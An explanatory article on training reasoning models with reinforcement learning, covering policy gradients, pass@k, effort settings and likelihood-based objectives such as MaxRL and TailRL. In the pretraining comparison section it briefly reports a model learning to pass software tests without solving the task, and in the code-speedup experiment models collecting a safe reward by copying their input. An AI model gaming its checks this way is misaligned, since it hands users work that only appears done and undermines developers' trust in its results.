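# How language models are trained to use extra inference compute, and why that training takes the form of reinforcement learning

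## Next-token training, reinforcement learning and extra compute at inference

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it to imitate an enormous body of existing writing, in a stage called pretraining. Since 2024, most developers have added a second, increasingly expensive stage, in which the model attempts problems and its attempts are scored. Models with this second stage of training usually answer better when they get more computation while answering, known as inference compute or test-time compute. An inference-scaled model, which the industry usually calls a "reasoning model", is one whose training lets it turn more inference compute into better answers.

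The second stage of training is usually reinforcement learning, in which developers train the model to maximise a reward rather than to predict text, as in pretraining. The term describes this training objective, not the aims of the finished model. A model could come out of reinforcement learning with no interest in reward, and whether some models do acquire such an interest is a separate empirical question.

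### Predicting the next token

A language model assigns probabilities to text (Nathan Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). It processes text as tokens, which are chunks of words. A short, common word is often one token, while a long, rare word is often split into several. Based on the tokens so far, the model calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce an answer, software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

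Pretraining adjusts the network so that these probabilities fit existing text. For a text of m tokens x₁ … xₘ, the quantity to minimise is the next-token loss:

loss = −(1/m) · [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₘ | x₁ … xₘ₋₁)]

That is, take the probability the model gave to each token that really came next, take minus its logarithm, and average. A token the model was sure of adds almost nothing, and a token it thought nearly impossible adds a lot. Suppose the training text is "The cat slept", with each word a single token and these invented probabilities:

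| True token | Text before it | Probability of the true token | Minus natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | (start) | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| cat | The | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| slept | The cat | 0.4 | 0.92 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 1.30. A training step shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the probability of "cat" rises to 0.2 and the others don't change, the loss falls to 1.07.

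During training, the model is always given the true text so far, as in the second column of the table, even where it would have written something else. Suppose it gave "dog" the highest probability after "The". Generating text by itself, it might well have produced "dog" and continued from "The dog". In training, it still gets "The cat" at the third position. This practice is called teacher forcing, a name that Ronald Williams and David Zipser introduced in 1989 for an older kind of network. The model therefore learns to continue other people's text but gets no practice at continuing its own, including its mistakes. The loss also depends only on the match with the recorded text, so a wrong solution in the training data is as much a target as a right one.

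### Maximising a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts to score higher. For a language model, the prompt is the task, and the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. A rollout is one complete attempt that the policy writes, including any working before the answer. A grader scores the rollout, and that score is the reward.

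Graders can be very simple. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example prompt "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" A short program extracts the final answer from the rollout and gives a score of 1 if it matches 77. For a programming task, the grader runs the code against tests, such as checking that a Fibonacci function returns 55 for the tenth number. Some set-ups give 1 only if every test passes, while others give partial credit. These scores are called verifiable rewards. An explanation of opportunity cost can't be checked this way, so developers use a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer.

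Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy responds to prompt x with rollout y, and R(x, y) for the reward. The probability of a whole rollout is the product of its token probabilities, just as "The cat slept" above had probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.02. Training then tries to make the expected reward as large as possible:

J = average over prompts x of Σ π(y | x) · R(x, y), summed over all possible rollouts y

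With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected reward is the success rate. If 30 per cent of the policy's attempts at the prime-number question end in 77, the expected reward on that prompt is 0.3, however the successful attempts are worded. There are too many possible texts to sum over, so the trainer estimates J from samples. Lambert describes the cycle as sampling several answers to each of many questions, taking gradient steps towards the correct ones, and repeating.

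Next-token training and reinforcement learning both train the same network through the token probabilities it outputs. Calculating the next-token loss requires a text for the model to copy, while the expected reward requires only a way to score what the model wrote. A developer who knows that the answer to a problem is 77 but has no worked solution can therefore still use reinforcement learning to train the model on that problem.

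### Ways to spend compute on an answer

Generating each token takes roughly one pass through the network, so the most direct way for a model to use more compute is to write more text before answering. This text is called the chain of thought. A model that works through a problem in 5,000 tokens uses roughly 5,000 passes, while a direct reply might use fifty. Each token can build on the ones before it, so the model can check a step or abandon an approach.

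Another way is to make many attempts at the same problem in parallel. Here no attempt can learn from another, but the chance that at least one succeeds goes up quickly. If a model solves a problem with probability p on any single attempt, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.1 and k = 8 this is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 0.57. With 32 attempts it is about 0.97.

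The p in the formula is the success rate on a single problem, and using a benchmark average instead can mislead badly. A model with average accuracy 0.1 might solve every problem one time in ten, which gives a pass@8 of 0.57. It might also solve a tenth of the problems every time and the rest never, which gives a pass@8 of 0.1. Evaluators also have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. If c out of n attempts are correct, Lambert's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* gives the standard estimate as 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n include a correct one. With 2 correct out of 20 and k = 8, the estimate is 0.65. Putting 2/20 into the simple formula gives 0.57, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

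Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right, but a user normally wants one answer, so the system must choose among its attempts. Majority voting takes the most common final answer. Best-of-N samples N answers and keeps the one that a scorer ranks highest. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the company's model o1, shows how much the choice matters. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, o1 averaged 74 per cent with one attempt per problem, 83 per cent with a majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93 per cent when a learned scorer ranked 1,000 attempts. OpenAI also entered a version with further programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, under a limit of 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points when tests and a learned scorer were used to select the submissions, whereas random selection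 would have averaged 156. When the limit was raised to 10,000 submissions, the model scored 362 without any selection, which was above the gold medal threshold.

A model can also use extra compute without producing extra text. The network can send its internal activations through the same layers several times before it outputs a token, so that a hard token gets more processing than an easy one. This is much less common than long chains of thought, and the intermediate steps are numbers that nobody can read directly.

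The last option is to divide a task among several agents, which are models that act in steps, usually with tools such as a web browser or a code runner. The agents work on separate parts and combine their results. Moonshot AI built this into its Kimi K2.5 model in January 2026 with 100 sub-agents, and raised the number to 300 with K2.6 in April. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol also supports multi-agent work in beta, according to *OpenAI Publishes Model Guide for GPT-6 Family* (2026). Unlike independent attempts at a single problem, the agents can do different things and use each other's findings. Developers combine all of these options, and each agent in a team may write a long chain of thought.

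### From o1 to effort settings

Game-playing programs have long used extra compute when choosing a move. *Guest Lecture*, Liu's write-up of a talk by OpenAI's Noam Brown, notes that search during play greatly improved poker and Go systems. Before late 2024, language models mostly answered quickly. When researchers did use repeated sampling or guided search, they generally applied it to a model that had not been trained for it.

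OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. The announcement included two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME with a single attempt per problem. One plotted accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plotted it against the compute used to answer. Accuracy rose steadily in both. The compute axes were logarithmic, so each doubling of compute added a roughly similar number of percentage points. Equal gains therefore required larger and larger increases in compute, and the gains must eventually shrink because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent.

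In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, its ordinary chat model at the time, scored 9.3 per cent on AIME with one attempt and 13.4 per cent with a vote among 64. Sixty-four times the compute therefore gained about four points, at least when the answer was chosen by vote. o1 scored 74.4 per cent with a single attempt. OpenAI credited reinforcement learning with teaching o1 to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when one failed. *o1 a technical primer* describes the result as implicit search, meaning that any exploration of alternatives happens within the chain of thought, with no separate search algorithm running alongside the model.

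DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025, with weights that anyone could download, and soon most of the industry was training models this way. In July 2026, Raschka wrote in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that most current language models are effectively reasoning models and that nearly every flagship lets the user choose how much it reasons. OpenAI documents seven values for this setting, from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts all of them. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists five. At "high" and above, that model reasons before almost every reply, even to a greeting. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude models set to "medium" may skip reasoning for simple questions.

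These settings influence how much a model writes but don't fix the number of tokens. In *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison*, Simon Willison asked several models for the same drawing at every level. GPT-6 Astra wrote 1,906 tokens at "low" and 12,638 at "max", and the price rose from about 10 cents to 63. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra wrote 2,312 tokens at "low", slightly fewer at "medium", and 21,390 at "max". One drawing per setting is thin evidence, but it fits OpenAI's description of the parameter as guidance to the model on how much to think.

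More effort is not always worthwhile. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 achieves most of the gain at the "high" effort level, and that the next level up raised scores on its internal coding tests only slightly while using many more tokens. Raschka points out that a smaller model at high effort can sometimes match a larger one at low effort. So, as Liu observes, a reader cannot tell how two systems compare from their benchmark scores without knowing the inference budget behind each score.

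### The order of training today

Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes three stages of current training. First, pretraining on large-scale web text produces the base model, which contains most of the finished system's knowledge. In the middle stage, developers continue training on the best of the web text and mix in written-out reasoning, so the model begins to produce chains of thought. This stage still minimises the next-token loss, but on different texts. It merges into supervised fine-tuning, which uses complete reasoning examples to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the third stage, and at the largest scale it now covers about a million task environments, many of them agent tasks with tools, and occupies more than 10,000 graphics processors for weeks.

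So much reasoning text now enters early in training that Lambert doubts whether a "true base model", one with minimal ability to write chains of thought, still exists even inside the laboratories. Comparisons between a base model and the same model after reinforcement learning need care, because the base model may already have learned much of the behaviour being studied.

Reinforcement learning's share of training compute has grown greatly in under two years. DeepSeek spent about 2.66 million processor-hours on pretraining the model behind R1 and 0.14 million on its reinforcement learning, about 5 per cent as much. For Beam, which Reflection AI released in October 2026, Lambert puts reinforcement learning at more than 1.7 times pretraining. For Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released a month later, he puts it at roughly four times, though that figure relies on a guess at the number of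 processors used in pretraining. Processor-hours also overstate the shift somewhat, because much of a reinforcement learning run is spent sampling rollouts, when the hardware does less arithmetic per hour than it does in pretraining.

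## Why learning to think before answering calls for a reward

Developers usually have plenty of questions with known answers, but very little of the intermediate reasoning that a model would need to copy in next-token training. The usual argument for reinforcement learning has three premises: there are no good chains of thought to copy, gradients cannot pass through sampled text, and a grader can check only the final answer. All three hold well enough for most current training, but each has exceptions, and each exception makes a different kind of method possible.

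### The sum over hidden thoughts

Let x be the prompt, z the chain of thought ("thought" for short) and y the final answer, so that a rollout is now z followed by y. The model writes thought z with probability π(z | x). Let s(z) be the probability that it then gives a right answer. Many different thoughts can end in the same answer, so the overall chance of being right is a sum over all of them:

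p = Σ π(z | x) · s(z), summed over all possible thoughts z

This sum has too many terms for a computer to evaluate. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible thoughts of 1,000 tokens each. If a computer could evaluate the sum, developers could train on it directly, because the probabilities are smooth functions of the network's weights, so p has a gradient that each training step could follow upwards.

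Training a model to copy good thoughts would avoid the sum, since next-token training needs only one text at a time. But Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* that chains of thought rarely appear in raw training data. A textbook solution tends to leave out the dead ends and the checking, and web text doesn't label which ways of thinking would help a particular model reach right answers.

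Another approach, sampling a single thought, scoring the answer, and differentiating the score with respect to the weights, fails because sampling picks whole tokens. If a tiny change in the weights moves the probability of "therefore" from 0.31 to 0.3101, the sampled token almost always stays the same, and so do the later tokens and the score. Rarely, the token changes and the score jumps. The derivative is either zero or undefined, so it can't be used to improve the weights.

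### The policy-gradient identity

The way round is to hold the sampled text fixed and ask how its probability changes. Let u stand for a whole rollout, R(u) for its reward and J for the expected reward, which equals p when rewards are 1 and 0. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the network's weights,

∇J = Σ R(u) · ∇π(u | x), summed over all possible rollouts u

because the weights affect how probable a rollout is but not what score the grader gives it. This is still an impossibly long sum. The rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇log π = ∇π / π, rearranges to ∇π = π · ∇log π, and substituting that gives

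∇J = Σ π(u | x) · R(u) · ∇log π(u | x)

Each term now includes the factor π(u | x), so the sum is an average over the model's own rollouts. A trainer can estimate it by sampling some rollouts and averaging R(u) · ∇log π(u | x) over them. Ronald Williams published this procedure in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, and the policy-gradient methods now used for language models derive from it.

The reward enters only as a number, so the grader doesn't have to be differentiable. The other factor, log π(u | x), is the sum of the log-probabilities of the rollout's tokens, which pretraining already differentiates. With rewards of 1 and 0, the update for a correct rollout is therefore a next-token training step on that rollout, and a wrong rollout produces no update. Davis and Recht (2025) likewise observe in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that most reinforcement learning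 for language models looks like supervised learning, except that the model being trained generates the outputs.

Trainers usually subtract a constant baseline b from the reward R(u). This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all rollouts add up to 1 and ∇log π therefore averages to zero over the model's own rollouts. When b is near the current success rate, training makes wrong rollouts less likely as well as making right ones more likely, and the gradient estimate is usually less noisy.

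No choice of baseline helps if the model never succeeds. When every sampled rollout scores 0, the estimate contains no information about which direction is better. Davis and Recht stress that no version of the policy gradient, however sophisticated, avoids this problem, so either the model or the engineer must be able to produce some correct answers.

### An example with three thoughts

Suppose the model has only three possible thoughts for some problem and assigns each one a logit, a raw score that the softmax function converts into a probability. The gradient of the average success rate p with respect to the logit of thought z is π(z) · (s(z) − p), where π(z) is the thought's probability and s(z) is its success rate.

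| Thought | Probability | Success rate | Contribution to p | Gradient on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | −0.112 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | +0.048 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | +0.064 |

Overall success is 0.26. Thought A succeeds less often than that, so it loses probability, while B and C gain. One step of size 1 along this gradient changes the probabilities to about 0.66, 0.22 and 0.11, and raises overall success to 0.28. Once overall success passes 0.5, thought B is also below average and starts to lose probability to C.

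The trainer has only samples to work from, and some of them change the logits in the wrong direction. Without a baseline, each success with thought A raises A's logit by 0.3, and each success with B or C lowers it by 0.7. The model uses A and happens to be right in 7 per cent of attempts, and it succeeds with B or C in another 19 per cent. The average change is 0.07 × 0.3 − 0.19 × 0.7 = −0.112, as in the table, but a trainer who took only a few samples could easily strengthen A, the worst thought.

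Suppose the developer instead trains the same model by imitation, on a corpus that contains the three thoughts in the proportions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. In next-token training, the gradient on each logit is the thought's frequency in the corpus minus its probability under the model, which is zero for all three thoughts here. The model still uses thought A seven times in ten and succeeds 26 per cent of the time, because the gradient does not depend on the success rates.

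### A reward inside the likelihood

The contrast with imitation suggests that a prediction objective cannot tell good thoughts from bad ones. It can, if the developer asks the model to predict only the answer and leaves the thought open. Suppose each problem comes with a reference answer y. The probability that the model gives this answer is

p(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) · π(y | x, z), summed over all possible thoughts z

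and the developer wants to maximise its logarithm, as in pretraining. Statisticians call z a latent variable, meaning one that the data do not show. Differentiating and using the same logarithm rule gives

∇log p(y | x) = average over sampled z of [π(y | x, z) / p(y | x)] · [∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(y | x, z)]

The first bracket measures how well the thought predicts the answer, relative to the model's average thought. It multiplies ∇log π(z | x) exactly as R(u) did in the policy gradient, so it acts as a reward even though the developer has not chosen one. The remaining term, ∇log π(y | x, z), is ordinary supervised training on the answer given the thought.

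If the success rates in the example are the probabilities of giving the reference answer, the "reward" is only a weight in a training update. The three thoughts have weights of 0.38, 1.92 and 3.46. The gradients on their logits are −0.431, +0.185 and +0.246, which are the earlier values divided by 0.26.

Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*, compared reinforcement learning with maximum likelihood for a system that turned instructions into short programs. They knew the correct result of each program but not the program itself, which corresponded to the hidden thought. They showed that the expected reward and the likelihood are equal for a single example. Over a dataset, reinforcement learning maximises the sum of these values, while maximum likelihood maximises their product. *Learning from Executions for Semantic Parsing* (2021) made the same comparison and reported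 that, in initial experiments, reinforcement learning had trouble converging while the likelihood version did not.

The identity also works in the other direction. Davis and Recht describe a way to do supervised learning by trial and error. The model samples answers until one matches the label, then takes a training step on that answer. On average, these steps follow the gradient of the standard log-loss. The method would be extremely slow for long answers, but it shows that the two objectives are mathematically close.

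To use the likelihood gradient, a trainer has to handle its denominator, p(y | x), which is the same intractable sum as before. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) uses a method called TRICE, which keeps one thought per problem in memory, replaces it whenever a newly sampled thought leads to the right answer, and trains on the correct thoughts in memory. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) adds a second distribution over thoughts that also depends on a hint about the answer, and maximises a lower bound on the likelihood.

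Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, avoid the second model. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so the average of log π(y | x, z) over sampled thoughts is a lower bound on log p(y | x). In the example the bound is −1.76 and the true value is −1.35. The gradient of the bound for one sampled thought is

log π(y | x, z) · ∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(y | x, z)

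which is a REINFORCE update with the log-probability of the reference answer as the reward, plus a supervised update on the answer. Averaging the probabilities over several sampled thoughts before taking the logarithm brings the bound closer to the true value. None of this needs a program that can judge answers, only a reference to predict, so it extends to data such as written proofs.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared several such rewards on two models of about 3 billion parameters. When Qwen 2.5 always chose its most likely token, it solved 56.8 per cent of a standard set of mathematics problems after training with the log-probability reward and 55.9 per cent after training with ordinary 0/1 rewards. But when it sampled its tokens, it solved only 44.2 per cent with log-probability training, compared with 55.4 per cent with 0/1 training. A log-probability reward heavily penalises the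 model for giving the right answer a near-zero probability, so the model learns to spread some probability over every plausible answer, and sampling then picks wrong ones more often.

On long proofs, training with the log-probability reward shrank Llama 3.2's average thought from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting. The model then predicted the reference proofs exactly as well as one fine-tuned on them without thoughts. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that before training, shorter thoughts went with better predictions, which would explain why training initially shortened them. When they forced the thoughts to stay long, performance dropped. Tang and colleagues eventually beat fine-tuning on proofs, but after roughly ten times as much training. So the likelihood gradient reinforces whichever thoughts help to predict the answer, and for long answers, the thoughts that work best within a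 modest training budget may be almost empty.

The formula that turns the answer's probability into a reward also matters. A model has almost no chance of reproducing a long proof word for word, whatever it thinks first, and in these experiments a reward equal to that raw probability taught the models almost nothing about proofs. *RLPR* (2025) instead averages the probabilities of the individual answer tokens, because multiplying them made the reward noisy and too sensitive to small changes such as synonyms. The raw probability works well for short answers. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), if only one answer string counts as correct, computing its probability gives an estimate with no more variance than sampling an answer and checking it.

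### From the success rate to its logarithm

On a single problem, expected reward and log-likelihood push the model in the same direction, but they weight problems differently. If p is the probability that the model solves a problem, then ∇log p = ∇p / p, so a problem it solves one time in a hundred gets a hundred times more weight under log-likelihood than under expected reward. Phan and colleagues gave this as a reason to prefer log-likelihood, because under expected reward difficult problems contribute so little to the update that the model may "give up" on them.

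*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), published in February, builds a training method called MaxRL on this difference. It starts from the standard series for the logarithm:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Since (1 − p)^k is 1 − pass@k, differentiating term by term gives

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term. Keeping the first T terms gives a family of objectives that ranges from expected reward (T = 1) to full maximum likelihood and weights each problem by (1 − (1 − p)^T) / p.

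| Success rate p | Weight under expected reward | Weight with T = 16 | Weight under log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

MaxRL requires only a small change to the REINFORCE training code. For N rollouts on a problem, of which K are correct, REINFORCE sums ∇log π(u | x) over the correct rollouts and divides by N. MaxRL divides by K instead, and makes no update if K is zero. With 2 correct rollouts out of 16, each correct rollout has a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/16.

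This works because a correct rollout gives, on average, the gradient of log p. The estimate is right on average whenever at least one rollout succeeds, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Multiplying the gradient of log p by this probability gives exactly the gradient of the objective with T = N. In ordinary reinforcement learning, extra rollouts only reduce noise, but in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to maximum likelihood. The practical version also subtracts a baseline, which lowers T to N − 1.

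The first experiment used image classification, where exact maximum likelihood is easy to compute. With enough samples, MaxRL closely matched exact maximum likelihood, while REINFORCE made little progress when the starting success rate was low. The second experiment used a small network trained on a million different mazes. RLOO, a policy-gradient method whose baseline for each attempt is the average reward of the others, did worse with 128 attempts per maze than MaxRL did with 4.

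For language models, the main comparison was with GRPO, a widely used method that also divides by the spread of the rewards. After 1,000 training steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems, Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained with MaxRL matched or beat the single-attempt accuracy of those trained with GRPO on four benchmarks. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, MaxRL also had better pass@k than both GRPO and the base model. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same coverage. Most users of a mathematics model have no perfect checker, so this gain applies mainly to programming with good tests and to formal proof.

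*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* presents log p, where p is the probability of a correct answer, as the principled objective and expected reward as a workaround for non-differentiable sampling. Davis and Recht, writing a few months earlier, were sceptical of such claims. They analysed objectives of the form h(p), where h is any increasing function, and saw no reason to prefer another h to p itself. Every h would have the same solution if the training set had one problem, and a sufficiently flexible model would reach p = 1 on all problems under any h. They also noted that log p is a true maximum-likelihood objective only when a problem has a single correct answer.

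Both positions are compatible with the experiments. The choice of h makes no difference to a perfect learner, but actual training runs stop early and start with very low success rates on many problems, where the weights in the table differ most. How much extra weight to give hard problems is therefore a practical question. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) replaces the weight 1/p with p^(−γ), where γ = 0 gives expected reward, γ = 1 gives maximum likelihood and larger values give hard problems even more weight. The paper derives an unbiased estimator for every γ and calculates its noise.

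When one of 16 rollouts on a problem succeeds, ordinary reinforcement learning multiplies the direction given by that success by 1/16, MaxRL by 1, and RL2ML with γ = 2 by 8.5. RL2ML at this setting therefore makes a very large update based on one rollout, which may have been lucky. Zheng concludes that the best γ depends on the evaluation metric, how readily training changes each problem's success rate, and the noise, so maximum likelihood is a useful reference point but not always the best choice. He supports this with proofs and stylised curves, but did not train any models.

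### Rewards that come in degrees

MaxRL works only with rewards of 0 or 1. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends it to rewards anywhere between 0 and 1 by treating each threshold t in that range as a pass mark. Expected reward is the average, over all thresholds, of the probability that a rollout scores above t. TailRL instead maximises the average of the logarithm of that probability. Its gradient is a sum like MaxRL's, with the expected best score among k attempts in place of pass@k.

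In training, TailRL divides one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the rollouts that exceed it. Suppose four rollouts score 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. Three of them exceed every threshold below 0.5, so each gets 0.5/3, or about 0.17. Only the last exceeds the thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, so it gets another 0.4, for a total of 0.57. It therefore gets 3.4 times as much credit as each rollout that scored 0.5, although its score is only 1.8 times as high.

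This matters most when a safe, mediocre answer is easy to find. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to make C++ programs run faster. A wrong program scored 0 and a correct one scored its speed-up, so returning the input unchanged scored 1. At the start, 74.4 per cent of rollouts were wrong, 23.5 per cent were correct but no faster, and 2.1 per cent were correct and faster. The models trained with GRPO and RLOO soon learned to copy the input. The model trained with TailRL made more mistakes but reached a mean reward of 2.92. On test programs, its best of 1,024 attempts averaged a 7.7-fold speed-up, against slightly under 1 for the other two.

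GRPO and RLOO were supposed to improve expected reward, and a mean reward of 2.92 is far better by that measure too. Copying was therefore a local optimum, and giving rare successes more weight helped the model avoid it.

In a task that required clicking on the right part of a screenshot, TailRL and RLOO had similar single-attempt accuracy, but TailRL did much better with repeated attempts. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with TailRL needed 8 attempts to match RLOO's success rate with 1,024, and the 7-billion-parameter model needed 4. On mazes, TailRL learned even when the starting policy found a shortest path only 0.01 per cent of the time, while the expected-reward methods failed. When the starting policy often found a shortest path, the methods performed about equally well.

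### Where the premises fail

The premise that there are no good thoughts to copy is weaker than it was in 2024, because developers now add written-out reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. The value of that text depends on whether it suits the model. Phan and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by tuning prompt vectors for Google's PaLM 2-M without changing its weights. Tuning on human-written reasoning gave 58.6 per cent accuracy. TRICE, which used the model's own successful reasoning, reached 74.7 per cent, or 77.7 with a better initial prompt. They suggest that much of what a model learns by imitation is style, since specifying how someone expressed an argument takes far more information than specifying the argument itself.

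*Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) helps explain the gap. A reference solution is one correct rollout among many, but imitation trains the model as if it were the only one. The gradient of log p instead averages over all correct rollouts, weighted by how likely the model is to write them. The paper's method has the model continue from the opening part of a reference solution, with a fallback that ensures every training text is correct. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) first trains a sampler to find thoughts that connect a question to its known answer, then fine-tunes on those thoughts. Supervised learning is possible in both cases, but only after suitable thoughts have been found.

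When the possible outcomes are few enough to list, training can avoid sampling, so gradients aren't blocked. Ramasubramanian and colleagues included one such task, in which a network drew a box around an object in an image. They could calculate the probability and score of every possible box, so they optimised the exact objective without sampling. This matched or beat training on the correct coordinates.

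The argument for a reward also fails when the intermediate steps are continuous numbers instead of tokens, because training can then differentiate through them. In a looped model, which applies the same layers repeatedly, a reward may add little. *SanSi* (2026) trained one such model with a reward and with a supervised loss, using three runs for each. Accuracy was 71.6 to 71.7 per cent with the reward and 71.3 to 72.6 per cent with the supervised loss. *ReGuLaR* (2026) replaces a written chain of thought with a sequence of internal states and trains them using a bound on the likelihood of the original reasoning text. This removes the obstacle of sampled tokens, but the model again needs examples of good reasoning to learn from.

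The last premise, that a grader can check only outcomes, creates a problem even where it holds, because a right answer does not prove that the reasoning was right. In the instruction-following task of Guu and colleagues, each example had on average at least 1,600 programs that produced the correct result, but almost all of them did not match the meaning of the instruction. One moved the person in the red shirt when the instruction was about the man in the yellow hat. Because a policy gradient weights successes in proportion to how often the model already produces them, a common wrong program could displace the one that matched the instruction.

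If the grader can also score intermediate steps, the trainer can reward progress directly. Setlur and Kumar, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, report that a model trained with outcome rewards on 12,000 mathematics problems rarely solved hard problems that the original model had never solved in many attempts, while a model trained with step-level rewards solved many of them. This is still reinforcement learning, with more frequent rewards. Better checking changes what the reward measures, but to train without any reward, a developer must either supply the thoughts or make the thinking differentiable.

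## How this training differs from pretraining

A policy-gradient step on a correct rollout is the same calculation as a next-token step on that rollout, but reinforcement learning and pretraining work very differently in practice and teach different things. Microsoft AI (2026) describes the base model behind its MAI-Thinking-1 as having broad knowledge but no set way to solve long tasks or allocate computation when answering. The company uses reinforcement learning to teach it both.

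Beam is a good case for comparison, because Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives figures for both stages of the same model.

| | Pretraining | Main reinforcement learning run |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 23.8 trillion tokens, mostly from the web and code | More than 100 million rollouts by the model |
| Feedback | A target for every token | A grade for each rollout |
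| Processors | 6,144 | About 10,500 |
| Duration | 21.9 days | About four weeks |

### A fixed corpus and a changing one

Beam's pretraining corpus existed before training started. It had 13.7 trillion unique tokens, and the model trained on each one 1.73 times on average. The model's outputs could not affect which data it trained on next.

For reinforcement learning, the developer prepares tasks instead of text. Reflection AI collected several million tasks and kept nearly one million, and the model attempted each one about a hundred times on average. The model learned from these attempts, so what it could learn depended on what it wrote. A model in pretraining can learn from a proof it would never have written, but in reinforcement learning it first has to write the proof, or at least something that scores better than its other attempts.

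A task that is too hard for a weak model may therefore be useful for training a stronger model and trivial for an even stronger one. Reflection AI removed tasks on which nearly all attempts failed or nearly all succeeded. It had to check why, since a task can look too hard because the model can't reach a website it needs, or too easy because the question gives away the answer. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) investigates how early a model can learn from its own attempts, using checkpoints from the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model.

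The changing data also makes quality control harder. During Beam's run, the model found new ways to pass software tests without solving the task. Reflection AI used a second model to check passing rollouts for this cheating, and had to keep updating that model's instructions as new ways to cheat appeared. A pretraining corpus can contain plenty of bad text, but new kinds don't appear in it as the model improves.

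Training is called on-policy when the text comes from the current version of the model. Large runs only approximate this, because they generate rollouts and update the weights at the same time. The tokens in Beam's training batches came, on average, from five versions earlier.

### How much a grade can convey

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p. Before the grader runs, the trainer is uncertain only about whether this attempt passed, so the grade conveys on average at most

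H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits

This is the entropy of a pass/fail outcome. It is highest, at 1 bit, when p is 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

| Success rate | Average bits per grade | Bits from a pass | Bits from a fail | Chance that 16 attempts all get the same grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 19% |
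| 0.01 | 0.08 | 6.6 | 0.014 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 10.0 | 0.001 | 98% |

On a hard problem, nearly every attempt predictably fails, so most grades give the trainer little information, though the rare pass is very informative. The last column matters for methods such as GRPO and RLOO, which compare attempts at the same problem and make no update when all the grades are equal. At a success rate of 1 per cent, 85 per cent of their groups of 16 attempts would produce no update.

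In pretraining, every token provides feedback. If the model gave a token probability q, that token carries −log₂ q bits, which is its next-token loss expressed in bits. With the probabilities used earlier, the three words of "The cat slept" carry 1.0, 3.3 and 1.3 bits. The total is 5.6 bits, which is more than five pass/fail grades can convey even at the best success rate. Some of this is noise that no model could predict, so the total is again an upper limit on what there is to learn.

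Rollouts are also long. *RL in the Wild* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of reinforcement learning of models in production, found that mathematics rollouts averaged 9,839 tokens. A single pass-or-fail grade on a rollout of that length provides at most about 0.0001 bits per token. If we assume, for illustration, that corpus text carries one bit per token, it provides about 10,000 times as much information per token as the grade does at a success rate of 50 per cent, and about 120,000 times as much at 1 per cent.

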